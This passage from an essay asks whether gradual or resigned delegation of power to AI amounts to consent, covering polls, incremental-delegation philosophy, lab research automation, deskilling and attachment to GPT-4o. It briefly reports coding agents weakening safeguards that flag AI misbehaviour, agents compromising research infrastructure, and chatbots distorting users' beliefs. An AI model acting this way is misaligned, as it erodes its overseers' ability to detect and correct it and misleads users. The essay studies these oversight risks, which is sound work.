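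A Rutgers University survey comes closer to measuring views on a handover. Its summary, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, concludes that people are fairly comfortable with AI having a role, but not with it making "the final call". The survey also found that 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. Other polls measure fear of AI, which is different from opposition to a handover. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but a frightened person might want a trustworthy AI in charge to keep the dangerous ones in check.

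So the American public does not seem to be hiding its opposition. It may still be resigned, but these questions would not detect that because they are about what people want and fear. To measure resignation, a pollster would also have to ask whether people expect a handover regardless of what the public wants, and whether they would resist one if resistance could work.

### Why belief in a handover may spread

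A person who expects something unwelcome can feel better by deciding it is not so bad. Before the 2000 American presidential election, the psychologists Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost gave people different forecasts of who would win. Partisans found a candidate's victory more desirable when it seemed more likely, even if they opposed that candidate.

Jan Kulveit, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks something similar could spread successionism. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), he treats ideas as competing for people's minds and asks which ones will spread, whether or not they are true. People who build AI are under particular strain because they know the arguments that it could end in disaster but want to think of themselves as good. The prospect of becoming obsolete is also sad, extinction is frightening, and nobody wants to be on the wrong side of history.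 Successionism has an advantage because it removes all this discomfort at once, by presenting AI builders as heroes and the replacement of humanity as progress.

Kulveit lists belief in inevitability among the ingredients of successionism, because it makes human obsolescence look like destiny rather than defeat. He quotes an essay in which Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil argue that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. He thinks successionism is less common than believing that the risk is small, or that it is better for the good guys to build AI first.

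Readers of the post objected that Kulveit was psychologizing his opponents instead of answering them. One pointed out that a very similar post could explain belief in AI risk, and another mentioned the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that part of its appeal is the feeling of having a secret, important insight. Kulveit granted that he should have used several ideologies as examples. But he maintained that successionism needs a special explanation, because it does not help anyone predict or build anything and almost no philosophers endorse it. He added that questions about ultimate value are so hard that people can find profound-sounding arguments for nearly any answer.

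The objection is right that explaining why people hold a belief doesn't prove the belief false. A mother who believes her missing son is alive because she cannot bear the alternative may still be right, and the police should keep looking, but her conviction isn't evidence that he is alive. Similarly, if people in AI companies believe in a handover because the belief comforts them, outsiders can learn very little from how many of them believe it, but the arguments still need an answer.

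It is unclear whether comfort is the cause. Kulveit expects the pressure to be greatest among people close to the development of advanced AI, and Teslo's estimate that support is higher inside the companies fits this. But support could also be higher there because those people know more, or because people who like the idea are more likely to take such jobs.

### Whether resignation is consent

A shopkeeper who stops opposing a bypass because she thinks it will be built anyway has not agreed to it. In *R v Day*, an English criminal case of 1841, Mr Justice Coleridge said that consent always involves submission, but that a person may submit without consenting. If parliament hands power to an AI system and the public goes along only because people think they can't stop it, the public has submitted without consenting.

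Someone who votes yes in a referendum because she thinks the handover is coming anyway has agreed to something, much as workers do when they sign a redundancy agreement because their manager says the factory will close. If the factory really is closing and the terms are fair, their agreement is valid, however unhappy they are. If the manager knew it would stay open, he has cheated them. Either way, they have agreed only to the terms on which they leave, so the owner cannot later claim that the workforce chose to close the factory.

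If a voter believes a handover is inevitable, her yes vote shows only that she prefers this handover to what she expects after a no vote, which may be a worse handover two years later. Suppose 70 of every 100 voters vote yes, but 40 of those 70 would have voted no if they had believed that a no vote could keep humans in charge. Then only 30 of the 100 wanted a handover.

People can still agree to something inevitable. John Locke imagined a man who is carried, asleep, into a room with someone he longs to talk to, and locked in. He wakes and stays gladly, without knowing that he could not leave. Likewise, a voter who really wants an AI government can consent to a handover that nobody could have stopped. The resigned voter is different because she would reject the handover if she thought it could be stopped.

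### If the prediction is true

A handover consists of things people do. Engineers build the system, ministers sign the orders and officials carry them out. Together they may be able to prevent a handover even when none of them could do so alone.

In the altered office, each of the 99 officials who complied may have believed that her own refusal would change nothing. She would have been wrong, because a second refusal would have led the officials with threshold 2 to refuse, then the one with threshold 3, and eventually everyone. None of them could know this, because they couldn't see one another's thresholds. Their prediction that the office would comply came true because they acted on it.

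So it matters who makes such predictions. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology's "prophets" of pushing a story in which godlike AI is inevitable and only they can keep humanity safe from it. People who would gain from a prediction and can help it come true by convincing others of it deserve the same scrutiny as any other adviser with a stake in the outcome. Some of them are surely sincere, though, and Teslo's acquaintance did not sound as if he was promoting anything.

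The forecasts have a mixed record. Ball argues that if someone had described today's AI systems to a believer in the silent consensus five or ten years ago, the believer would have predicted far more unemployment than there is now. That is a reason to doubt the forecasts, but they could still come true later. Ball accepts that he could be wrong, particularly if companies run entirely by AI begin to outcompete human ones. Competition is a common reason for thinking a handover is inevitable.

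Even if no amount of refusing could stop a handover, that would not make it rightful, any more than an army's strength gives it a right to the village it occupies. But it would then be sensible to bargain over the terms, such as the timing, the protections for individuals and any powers that people keep. A mistaken belief in inevitability also weakens people's position in that bargaining. A homeowner who thinks the state is certain to take her house for a bypass may accept the first price it offers. If she knew that the council had yet to vote, she could hold out for more or try to save the house.

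## Agreeing to each step of delegation but not to the result

An elderly widow lets her accountant pay her household bills. A year later he points out that this would be easier if he could also move money between her accounts, and she agrees. Since he now knows what she spends, it makes sense for him to choose her investments, and later to sign documents for her. After six years he can sell her house without asking. He never lied to her, and each request was reasonable when he made it, but she would have refused if he had asked for all of it on the first day.

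Her agreement to each step is not agreement to the whole arrangement. Each time, she agreed only to the step he described, and her previous agreement had already changed her situation. When he asked to choose her investments, she compared this with the current arrangement, in which he already moved her money, rather than with running her own affairs, which she had stopped doing some time before.

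A society could hand over its institutions one step at a time, without anyone believing a handover was inevitable or even thinking about one. A finance ministry might let an AI system prepare its forecasts, then draft the budget, then settle disputes between departments over it.

### Preferences over steps and over the whole

Call the starting position S₀ and the positions after each of n steps S₁, S₂ and so on up to Sₙ. Write A ≻ B for "A is better than B in this person's view". The widow's case then looks like this:

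Sₖ₊₁ ≻ Sₖ for every k from 0 to n − 1, and yet S₀ ≻ Sₙ.

This can happen if her preferences change along the way. If ≻ₖ stands for what she prefers while she is in position k, then Sₖ₊₁ ≻ₖ Sₖ at every step is compatible with S₀ ≻₀ Sₙ, because the two statements describe her preferences at different times. If her preferences were fixed and *transitive*, meaning that whenever she prefers A to B and B to C she also prefers A to C, the steps would imply Sₙ ≻ S₀, and she would prefer the result to her starting position.

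Votes can produce the same pattern even if nobody's preferences change. Imagine a country with three groups of equal size, which votes on three delegations to an AI system. Each delegation is worth one unit to two of the groups and costs the third group three units:

| | Farmers | Teachers | Shopkeepers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First delegation | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| Second delegation | −3 | +1 | +1 |
| Third delegation | +1 | −3 | +1 |
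| All three together | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each of the three delegations passes by two to one, but together they leave everybody worse off than at the start. If the country had voted on all three as a package, nobody would have voted for it.

### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn described a harder case in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990), with only one person, whose preferences stay the same. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with a dial that runs from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next, so every week he has a good reason to take the money. But he knows from the beginning that at the highest settings he would be in such pain that he would gladly give back his whole fortune to return to 0.

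Quinn thought the man could keep his preferences but should pick a reasonable stopping point in advance, by comparing settings far enough apart to feel different, and then stick to it. When he gets there he will want to turn the dial once more, but he foresaw that when he made the plan, so it gives him no new reason to abandon it. The plan's weakness is that any particular setting is a little arbitrary. If he planned to stop at 200, it is hard to explain why he should refuse $10,000 for a change he can't feel.

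Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy (1997) replied that the man should not treat every step as harmless. If 0 is painless and 1,000 is agony, some steps in between must make him worse off, even if he cannot tell which. Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore (2006) similarly argued that people often ignore small differences as a rule of thumb, and that a rational person drops the rule when following it would end in disaster. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman (2012) thought instead that the man has the vague goal of a life reasonably free of pain, which no single step ruins. He may therefore stop at any of a range of settings, as long as he does stop.

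These philosophers disagree about where the man's reasoning goes wrong, but none of them thinks he should end up at 1,000. Agreeing to each of the thousand steps would not prove that he wanted to be there.

Chrisoula Andreou (2006) applied the puzzle to pollution and argued that even a community whose members all want the same thing can damage its environment in this way. Delegation to AI is a harder problem in one respect, because nobody has lived under an AI government, while the man with the dial knows what the high settings are like.

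### Just steps and what they produce

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick wrote that "whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just". He compared this to logic, where valid reasoning from true premises leads only to true conclusions.

His example was the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. The reader starts with whatever distribution of money seems fair. A million fans then each drop 25 cents into a box with Chamberlain's name on it to watch him play, and he ends up with $250,000. Every fan gave the money freely, so Nozick thought they couldn't complain about the new distribution. In his view, people who never went to a game can't complain either, because they still have everything they had before.

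G. A. Cohen answered in *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain* (1977) that the fans agreed to pay for a game and may not have thought about what their payments would produce together. The payments gave one man enough money to have power over other people, possibly including the fans. Some fans might have kept their 25 cents if they had known this. Cohen also argued that the payments affected people who stayed at home, because what anyone can do with their own share depends on what others hold. The fans' children, too, never agreed to grow up in a society with such a rich man in it. Cohen proposed a stricter principle, under which the result is just if everyone would still have made the exchanges knowing what they would lead to.

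This may be too strict for ordinary trade. If 3,000 villagers each move to online banking because it saves them a trip, and the bank then closes its branch, most of them may be sorry to lose it. The bank has not wronged them, and failing to foresee the closure doesn't entitle any of them to have the branch back. But it would be odd for the bank to say that the village had chosen to lose its branch. Anyone who defends a handover by saying that people agreed to it needs a similar claim, that people chose the result. Nozick's principle doesn't support that claim, because a result can be fair to everyone even if they didn't choose it.

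Nozick's *Tale of the Slave*, in which no single step clearly ends the slavery, can also be told in reverse. It then starts with a citizen who has a vote, takes away one small freedom at a time, and ends with a slave under a brutal master. It is just as hard to say at which step the citizen stopped being free, but he is clearly not free at the end. So if nobody can name a step at which people lost control of their institutions, that doesn't show whether they lost it.

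### How small steps accumulate

It is easy to underestimate how small losses add up. If people delegate twenty decisions, one after another, and each delegation leaves them with 95% of the say they had just before it, they end up with 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of their original say. They fall below half at the fourteenth step. The steps also seem to get smaller, since the first removes five percentage points of the original say and the twentieth removes less than two.

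Nobody can measure "say" this precisely, and the result depends heavily on how much each step takes away. If each step left people with 99% of the say they had before it, they would still have 82% after twenty steps. The calculation also never reaches zero, whereas a single step could remove the last human power to overrule the system.

The same calculation affects Nozick's comparison with logic, because a chain of steps guarantees a just result only if every step is just. If each of twenty agreements has a 95% chance of being free and informed, and the chances are independent, there is again about a 36% chance that all twenty are.

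People can also reach a point where turning back is no longer worthwhile. Suppose they would gain 100 units by avoiding the endpoint but lose k² units by undoing k steps. The loss might grow this fast because skills fade without practice, so each further step makes all the earlier ones harder to undo. After five steps, going back means losing 25 units, for a net gain of 75. After nine, the loss is 81 and the net gain is 19. After ten, the loss is 100 and there is no net gain. Anyone asked after step 12 whether to go back should say no, because they would lose 144 units to gain 100.

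That "no" is sincere and sensible, but it does not show that anyone wanted the endpoint. People may have taken each step for its own small benefit and noticed where the steps led only at step 11. The example assumes that stopping is not enough to avoid the endpoint, for instance because the system's role keeps growing unless somebody dismantles the arrangement. If people can stay at step 12, they can avoid the endpoint without reversing earlier steps.

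### AI research inside the laboratories

The companies that build AI are delegating their own research in steps like these. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote their own code until 2023, then began to ask chatbots for short pieces and paste them in. From 2025 they used agents that could edit whole files, and now they have agents that run code and pass hours of work to other agents. Before February 2025, Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company adopted. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, and by September more than 90%, according to the stock market filing that The Straits Times cites.

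These percentages overstate how much the company has handed over, because writing code doesn't include deciding what to build. Anthropic published a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. It also did the rating, which is a reason to treat the 26% with some caution.

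OpenAI's figures from November 2026 are consistent with this. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned, so the figures may overstate how much the agents improved. Success also varied widely by type of work, with a rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

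Researchers have delegated to AI much of the work of writing code, finding faults and running experiments, as well as part of the supervision. At Anthropic an automated reviewer reads proposed code changes before the company adopts them. Another system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for a closer look, and about 50 of those reach a person, according to IT之家. People can still read any record, but software largely decides which ones they see. This matters more for final control than the share of code that AI writes, because people can only overrule what they know about. In October OpenAI reported that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI.

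OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that people still make the larger decisions. They set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

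OpenAI has also shown that it can stop. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service used for training and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. But when it restricted work on its Astra model in August, about 85% of the computing power this freed went to other models.

Neither company has handed over final decision-making power, but both may have begun an "AI handoff" in the looser sense used by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) defines the term as the process by which people hand over "significant decision-making power" to AI systems. Apollo Research's *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), published on 23 November, warns about the risks of handoff, according to Mowshowitz's summary, and urges governments to quickly get a much clearer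 view of it through reports on how much of the work companies have automated.

A model's performance, or the sheer volume of its work, could prompt the next request to delegate. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked its models what they would have done next. Its best model in November 2025 made the better choice 51% of the time, and by April 2026 a newer one did so 64% of the time. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had chosen badly, so the result doesn't show that the models have better judgement in general. But a manager who sees such figures might reasonably let a model choose the next experiment. Anthropic also expects people to move from writing code to reviewing it, and says that human review will hold up progress if Claude produces code faster than people can read it, which would give people who had delegated the writing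 a reason to delegate the review too.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, caution against reading too much into a sequence like this. They trace a path in which people transfer authority, lose real influence, lose any realistic way to restore it, and end up permanently disempowered, and they insist that each transition needs its own argument. Delegation alone does not permanently disempower people who can still replace the systems and change the rules. At present the laboratories can do both, though they would lose something by doing so. According to EconoTimes, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents.

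### Whether foresight amounts to consent

An advocate of a handover could say that people who foresee the result of delegation and continue anyway have agreed to that result. Many people in the laboratories do foresee it. Anthropic's list of stages ends with a possible future one called "closing the loop", in which models build and train their successors. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI, whatever their original aims.

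The advocate has a point. A man who keeps borrowing against his house, knowing he will never be able to repay, can hardly complain when the bank takes it. Similarly, a company that has published a list of stages can't later claim that the last one surprised it.

But a woman who walks home through a rough part of town, knowing she may be robbed, does not consent to being robbed. The borrower's case is different because he took every step himself, could have stopped at any time and lost only what was his. A researcher who expects AI systems to take over her field may meet none of these conditions. If she refuses to use agents, her colleagues and rival companies will go on using them. Her decision to continue shows that she saw no point in stopping alone. Even if everyone at the company agreed to the result, they could agree only for themselves. Everybody else, like the people who never went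 to see Chamberlain play, would have to live with the result of exchanges they took no part in.

Foresight is also of little use to someone who doesn't know when to stop. In November Dario Amodei said that "we may want limits" on AI systems building new versions of themselves, and that he did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build one frontier model after another entirely on its own. The Straits Times notes that he did not say where the line should be. He is like a self-torturer who is sure he doesn't want setting 1,000 but has not yet chosen where to stop.

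### Institutions that nobody planned

Requiring agreement to the whole path seems too strict, because hardly any institution could meet that standard. Adam Ferguson observed in 1767 that nations stumble upon establishments that result from human action but not from any human design. Much of the English law of negligence developed this way, as judges settled one dispute after another, the most famous being a 1932 case in which a woman sued over a snail in a bottle of ginger beer. Voters never approved this body of law as a whole, but few people would want to abolish it for that reason.

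The objection has merit, because an institution can be good even if nobody agreed to it in advance, and the same could be true of government by AI. But defenders of such a government would then have to show that it is good, or that people accept it now, instead of pointing to a series of past agreements.

Being able to change an institution later makes up for much of the missing agreement. Parliament rewrote the law on faulty products in 1987. Unplanned steps also produced the rotten boroughs, such as Old Sarum, a hill that sent two members to Parliament long after nearly all its inhabitants had moved away. Parliament abolished these boroughs in 1832. People cannot make such corrections if the unplanned result is a system that no human office can overrule.

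### How much people need to know

Cohen's test is whether people would still have agreed if they had known the result. That is a high standard if it means knowing everything, and medicine requires less. A patient who agrees to six rounds of chemotherapy knows that there will probably be six, what they are for and what the likely harms are, even though she doesn't know how she will feel after the fourth. She can also stop after any of them. Her doctor asks her about the whole course. If he described only the first round, and raised each later round only after she had finished the one before, she would agree to six treatments without ever considering the whole course.

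For a series of delegations, people would similarly need to know where the series is likely to end and how each step makes the next more likely. They would also need to know in advance roughly when turning back will no longer be worthwhile. In the example with 100 units, somebody who learns at step 4 that reversal stops being worthwhile at step 10 can still act on the information, but by step 11 it is too late. The forecast would not have to be exact, but people would have to judge the likely end result as well as the next step.

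The laboratories' figures give outsiders part of this. They show how far delegation has gone but, apart from the survey about giving up staff, little about how hard it would be to undo. They also go out of date quickly. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values the agents' work at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. If use kept doubling each month, it would grow about eightfold between one quarterly report and the next.

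Quinn's advice can still be followed when nobody can predict the path. A parliament that lets an AI system draft the budget could decide at the outset which powers the system will never get. It could also require a separate vote on the whole arrangement before anyone extends it, or let the delegation lapse after a few years. If the parliament cannot tell which step will make turning back too expensive, it would do better to hold that vote early, since going back in the example costs 25 units after five steps and 81 after nine.

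## How dependence makes it costly to take control back

A restaurant that has bought its bread from a bakery for ten years would find it hard to start baking again. The cook who knew how has retired, tables stand where the oven was, and the regulars love the bakery's sourdough. The owner chose the bakery freely and may leave it whenever she likes, but leaving would now take months and a lot of money.

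People can get stuck relying on AI by losing skills, growing attached to a system or rebuilding their institutions around it. This is one reason each step of delegation can make the earlier ones harder to undo.

### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it only on randomly chosen days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before and 22.4% after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.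 The researchers suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less attentive when it is off.

However, a change in the patients rather than the doctors may explain the result. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find.

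Another oddity is that doctors using AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, slightly less often than before AI was introduced. One would expect this if the later patients simply had fewer adenomas. But Budzyń and colleagues point out that the later group included more men, who have more adenomas than women, so the rate should have risen.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill among doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment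 for differences between patients, that final rate was no better or worse than at the start.

Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. But AI never improved the experienced Norwegians' results, so they may not have relied on it much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

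Stephen Casner and colleagues reported in 2014 on 16 airline pilots who flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still handle the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised, but they had more trouble tracking their position without a map display and recognizing failed instruments. If this holds elsewhere, it is a problem for human oversight of AI, because overseeing a system mostly means noticing when something has gone wrong.

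A doctor or pilot who is out of practice can probably recover within weeks or months. A profession that has stopped training newcomers takes much longer to recover, because it also needs people who can teach them. Britain's submarine shipyard lost so many designers and skilled workers during a gap in orders in the 1990s that its next class of submarine ran years late, and engineers from an American company had to help. A finance ministry that let an AI system draft its budgets could call back retired officials after three years, but after thirty years few if any would be able to return.

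### Relying on AI for judgement

People can also keep their skills but stop using their own judgement. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They call someone *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect what she really values, and her actions don't fit those values.

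In one example, someone is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI might lead her to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure her into putting the economy first, or write her a public comment that does not express her view. Losing a skill does not count as disempowerment by itself. For example, a sailor who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars still gets where she wants to go.

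Conversations rarely reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. By their definition, a doctor who controls a patient's prescriptions also has this potential, even if he never misuses that control.

The study covered 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant ones, and a stronger model rated the rest for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions, on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". The potential to distort beliefs was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe ratings for value judgements or actions were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Some users asked Claude to write their romantic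 messages word for word, sent them, and later told Claude things like "it wasn't me".

The researchers also rated more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, rising sharply around June. The researchers could not tell why. People may have come to trust Claude more, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings.

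Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with this potential more often than to conversations in general. Ratings were much lower when there were signs that users had actually acted against their own values, partly because those signs included regret. But when users had adopted false beliefs, their ratings stayed above average. People who do not know that a chatbot has misled them have no reason to mark it down, so user satisfaction is poor evidence that reliance on AI is harmless.

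Anthropic was studying its own product. Two of the four authors worked there at the time, and Claude did the rating. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The other two authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so they may have been inclined to find a problem. Because the study looked at single conversations, it cannot show whether people had lost the habit of deciding for themselves, or how quickly they regain it.

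### Attachment to a system

Someone who could manage well without an AI system may still not want to give it up. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 people agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they chose. They measured emotional dependence, which includes distress at being separated from the chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 5. After one week, the average was only 1.45.

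People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up more dependent on it, even after accounting for their earlier scores. But they chose how long to talk, so growing dependence may have caused the longer conversations. The conditions the researchers assigned had small and rather surprising effects. For the same amount of time spent with the chatbot, people who used the expressive voice were slightly less dependent than those who typed, and personal topics led to slightly less dependence than letting people choose their topic.

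The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how much dependence chatbots cause overall. The researchers also paid each participant $100, according to the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). People who seek out a chatbot for company may become much more attached than these paid participants.

Participants in the trial talked to GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT for most users when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Thousands of people protested within hours, and OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% described depending on it for work, with some overlap. One student said that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Others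 objected to losing the choice between models. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who didn't mind the change had little reason to post.

The reprieve lasted six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that newer models had become warmer and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates its popularity, because free users could not choose it. With more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, 0.1% could still be several hundred thousand people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users built their own imitations.

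The campaign was still going in October. One campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that the company would not have to keep running GPT-4o itself, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 量子位. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) analysed 61,846 posts from the campaign and concluded that a technically newer model does not necessarily replace an older one for its users.

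A critic quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* saw the protest as evidence that the model was unsafe, because he thought it had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. He may be right about some users, but people also protest when a council closes a good library, so the protest alone doesn't show that the attachment was unhealthy.

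Users' attachment to GPT-4o delayed its withdrawal but did not stop it. Most users seem to have moved on within months, while a small number were still grieving after a year. A government might find it harder to withdraw an AI system. OpenAI could offer a similar model as a replacement, and it did not need its users' votes. A minister who wanted to put officials back in charge in place of a popular AI system would have neither advantage.

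### Institutions rebuilt around a system

Businesses that built software on GPT-4o face a mild form of institutional dependence. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) explains that OpenAI will stop offering the model to outside developers in January 2027. OpenAI gave three months' notice, although it promises at least six in its policy. Some businesses will have to search old website plugins and databases to find out whether they use the model at all. The replacement can break older code, and companies that trained their own versions of GPT-4o will lose them. Still, these businesses only have to exchange one model for another, which should take weeks or months.

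Going back to human work is much harder. In May 2021, criminals locked the Irish health service out of many of its computer systems. Staff returned to pen and paper, hospitals cancelled appointments, and it took about four months to restore the systems. To work on paper permanently, the health service would have had to hire clerks, find room for the files and redesign much of what it does.

A finance ministry that drafts its budgets with an AI system might become dependent on it in the same way. Because the system drafts a budget in an afternoon, parliament shortens the timetable from six months to two weeks. Other departments start sending their figures in a format that only the system can use, and the ministry gives up two floors of its building. Each of these changes saves money. To return to human drafting, the country would have to reverse them all at about the same time, which could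 take years even if many people still knew how to write a budget.

### When dependence undermines consent

Dependence does not invalidate consent by itself. A woman whose kidneys have failed will die without dialysis, but she can validly consent to each session. Her agreement would be invalid if the clinic said it would treat her only if she signed over her house. The clinic would then be using her dependence to get something it had no right to, like a power company that owes a country two years' notice but threatens to cut it off at once unless people vote for a handover. (The law also has special rules for relationships of trust, such as that between doctor and patient.)

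Dependence can also cast doubt on the agreement that started it. A patient who takes sleeping pills after her doctor has warned her that they are addictive has accepted that risk. If the doctor knew and didn't tell her, she agreed to take something to help her sleep, but she didn't agree to the addiction that followed.

People depend on doctors, electricity and money too, and few of them think that this makes their agreement to use these things worthless. These cases differ from each other, and from reliance on AI, in several ways:

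| | Can people leave? | Is the provider accountable? | Did people foresee the dependence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | They can change doctor, but can hardly do without medicine | Yes, to regulators and courts | Mostly |
| Electricity | They can often change supplier, but can hardly do without power | Yes, to regulators and courts | Partly |
| Money | Hardly | Central banks answer to governments or parliaments, if loosely | No, it grew over centuries |
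| GPT-4o | They could use another chatbot, but could not keep the model | Mainly to customers and investors | Probably few did |
| An AI system with final authority | Only if the system lets them | No | They could, from the evidence so far |

Money does badly on both exit and foresight. People tolerate this largely because a parliament can change the central bank's mandate, so accountability seems able to make up for the lack of an exit. The economist Albert Hirschman, on whom both Lai and Wu draw, distinguished between *exit*, leaving an organisation that is getting worse, and *voice*, complaining to it. A company has more reason to listen to complaints from customers who could leave. The GPT-4o users who complained were paying for a service they could cancel, which probably helped them get the model back.

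After a handover, people could neither leave the system nor hold it accountable, because no human office could overrule it. They could still complain, but the system would decide whether to act on their complaints.

Civilisation is built on dependence, as an advocate of a handover might point out. Hardly anyone can make their own shoes, but this does little harm because plenty of shoemakers still can, and a customer who gets bad shoes can go to a different shop. Dependence on AI might remove both safeguards. The last people who know how to run a tax office might retire at about the same time in every country, and the only alternative to one AI system might be another from a similar company.

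Planning ahead helps a government most before it depends on the system. Before signing anything, a government that still has capable officials can insist on long notice periods and a right to inspect the system, and it can walk away if the provider refuses. If it waits until it cannot manage without the system, it can still ask for these terms, but the provider no longer has much reason to agree.

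## What people can refuse once their labour is no longer needed

If a hotel's cooks refuse to work on Christmas Day, the manager has to offer them something, because without them the guests get no dinner. If she later buys a kitchen that runs itself, the cooks can still refuse to work, but she has no reason to bargain with them.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could put nearly everybody in the cooks' position, with governments as well as employers. This could happen without people losing any legal rights. They could still strike, vote and boycott, but doing so would have much less effect.

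### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

The argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems serving them in two ways. They do so explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
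3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

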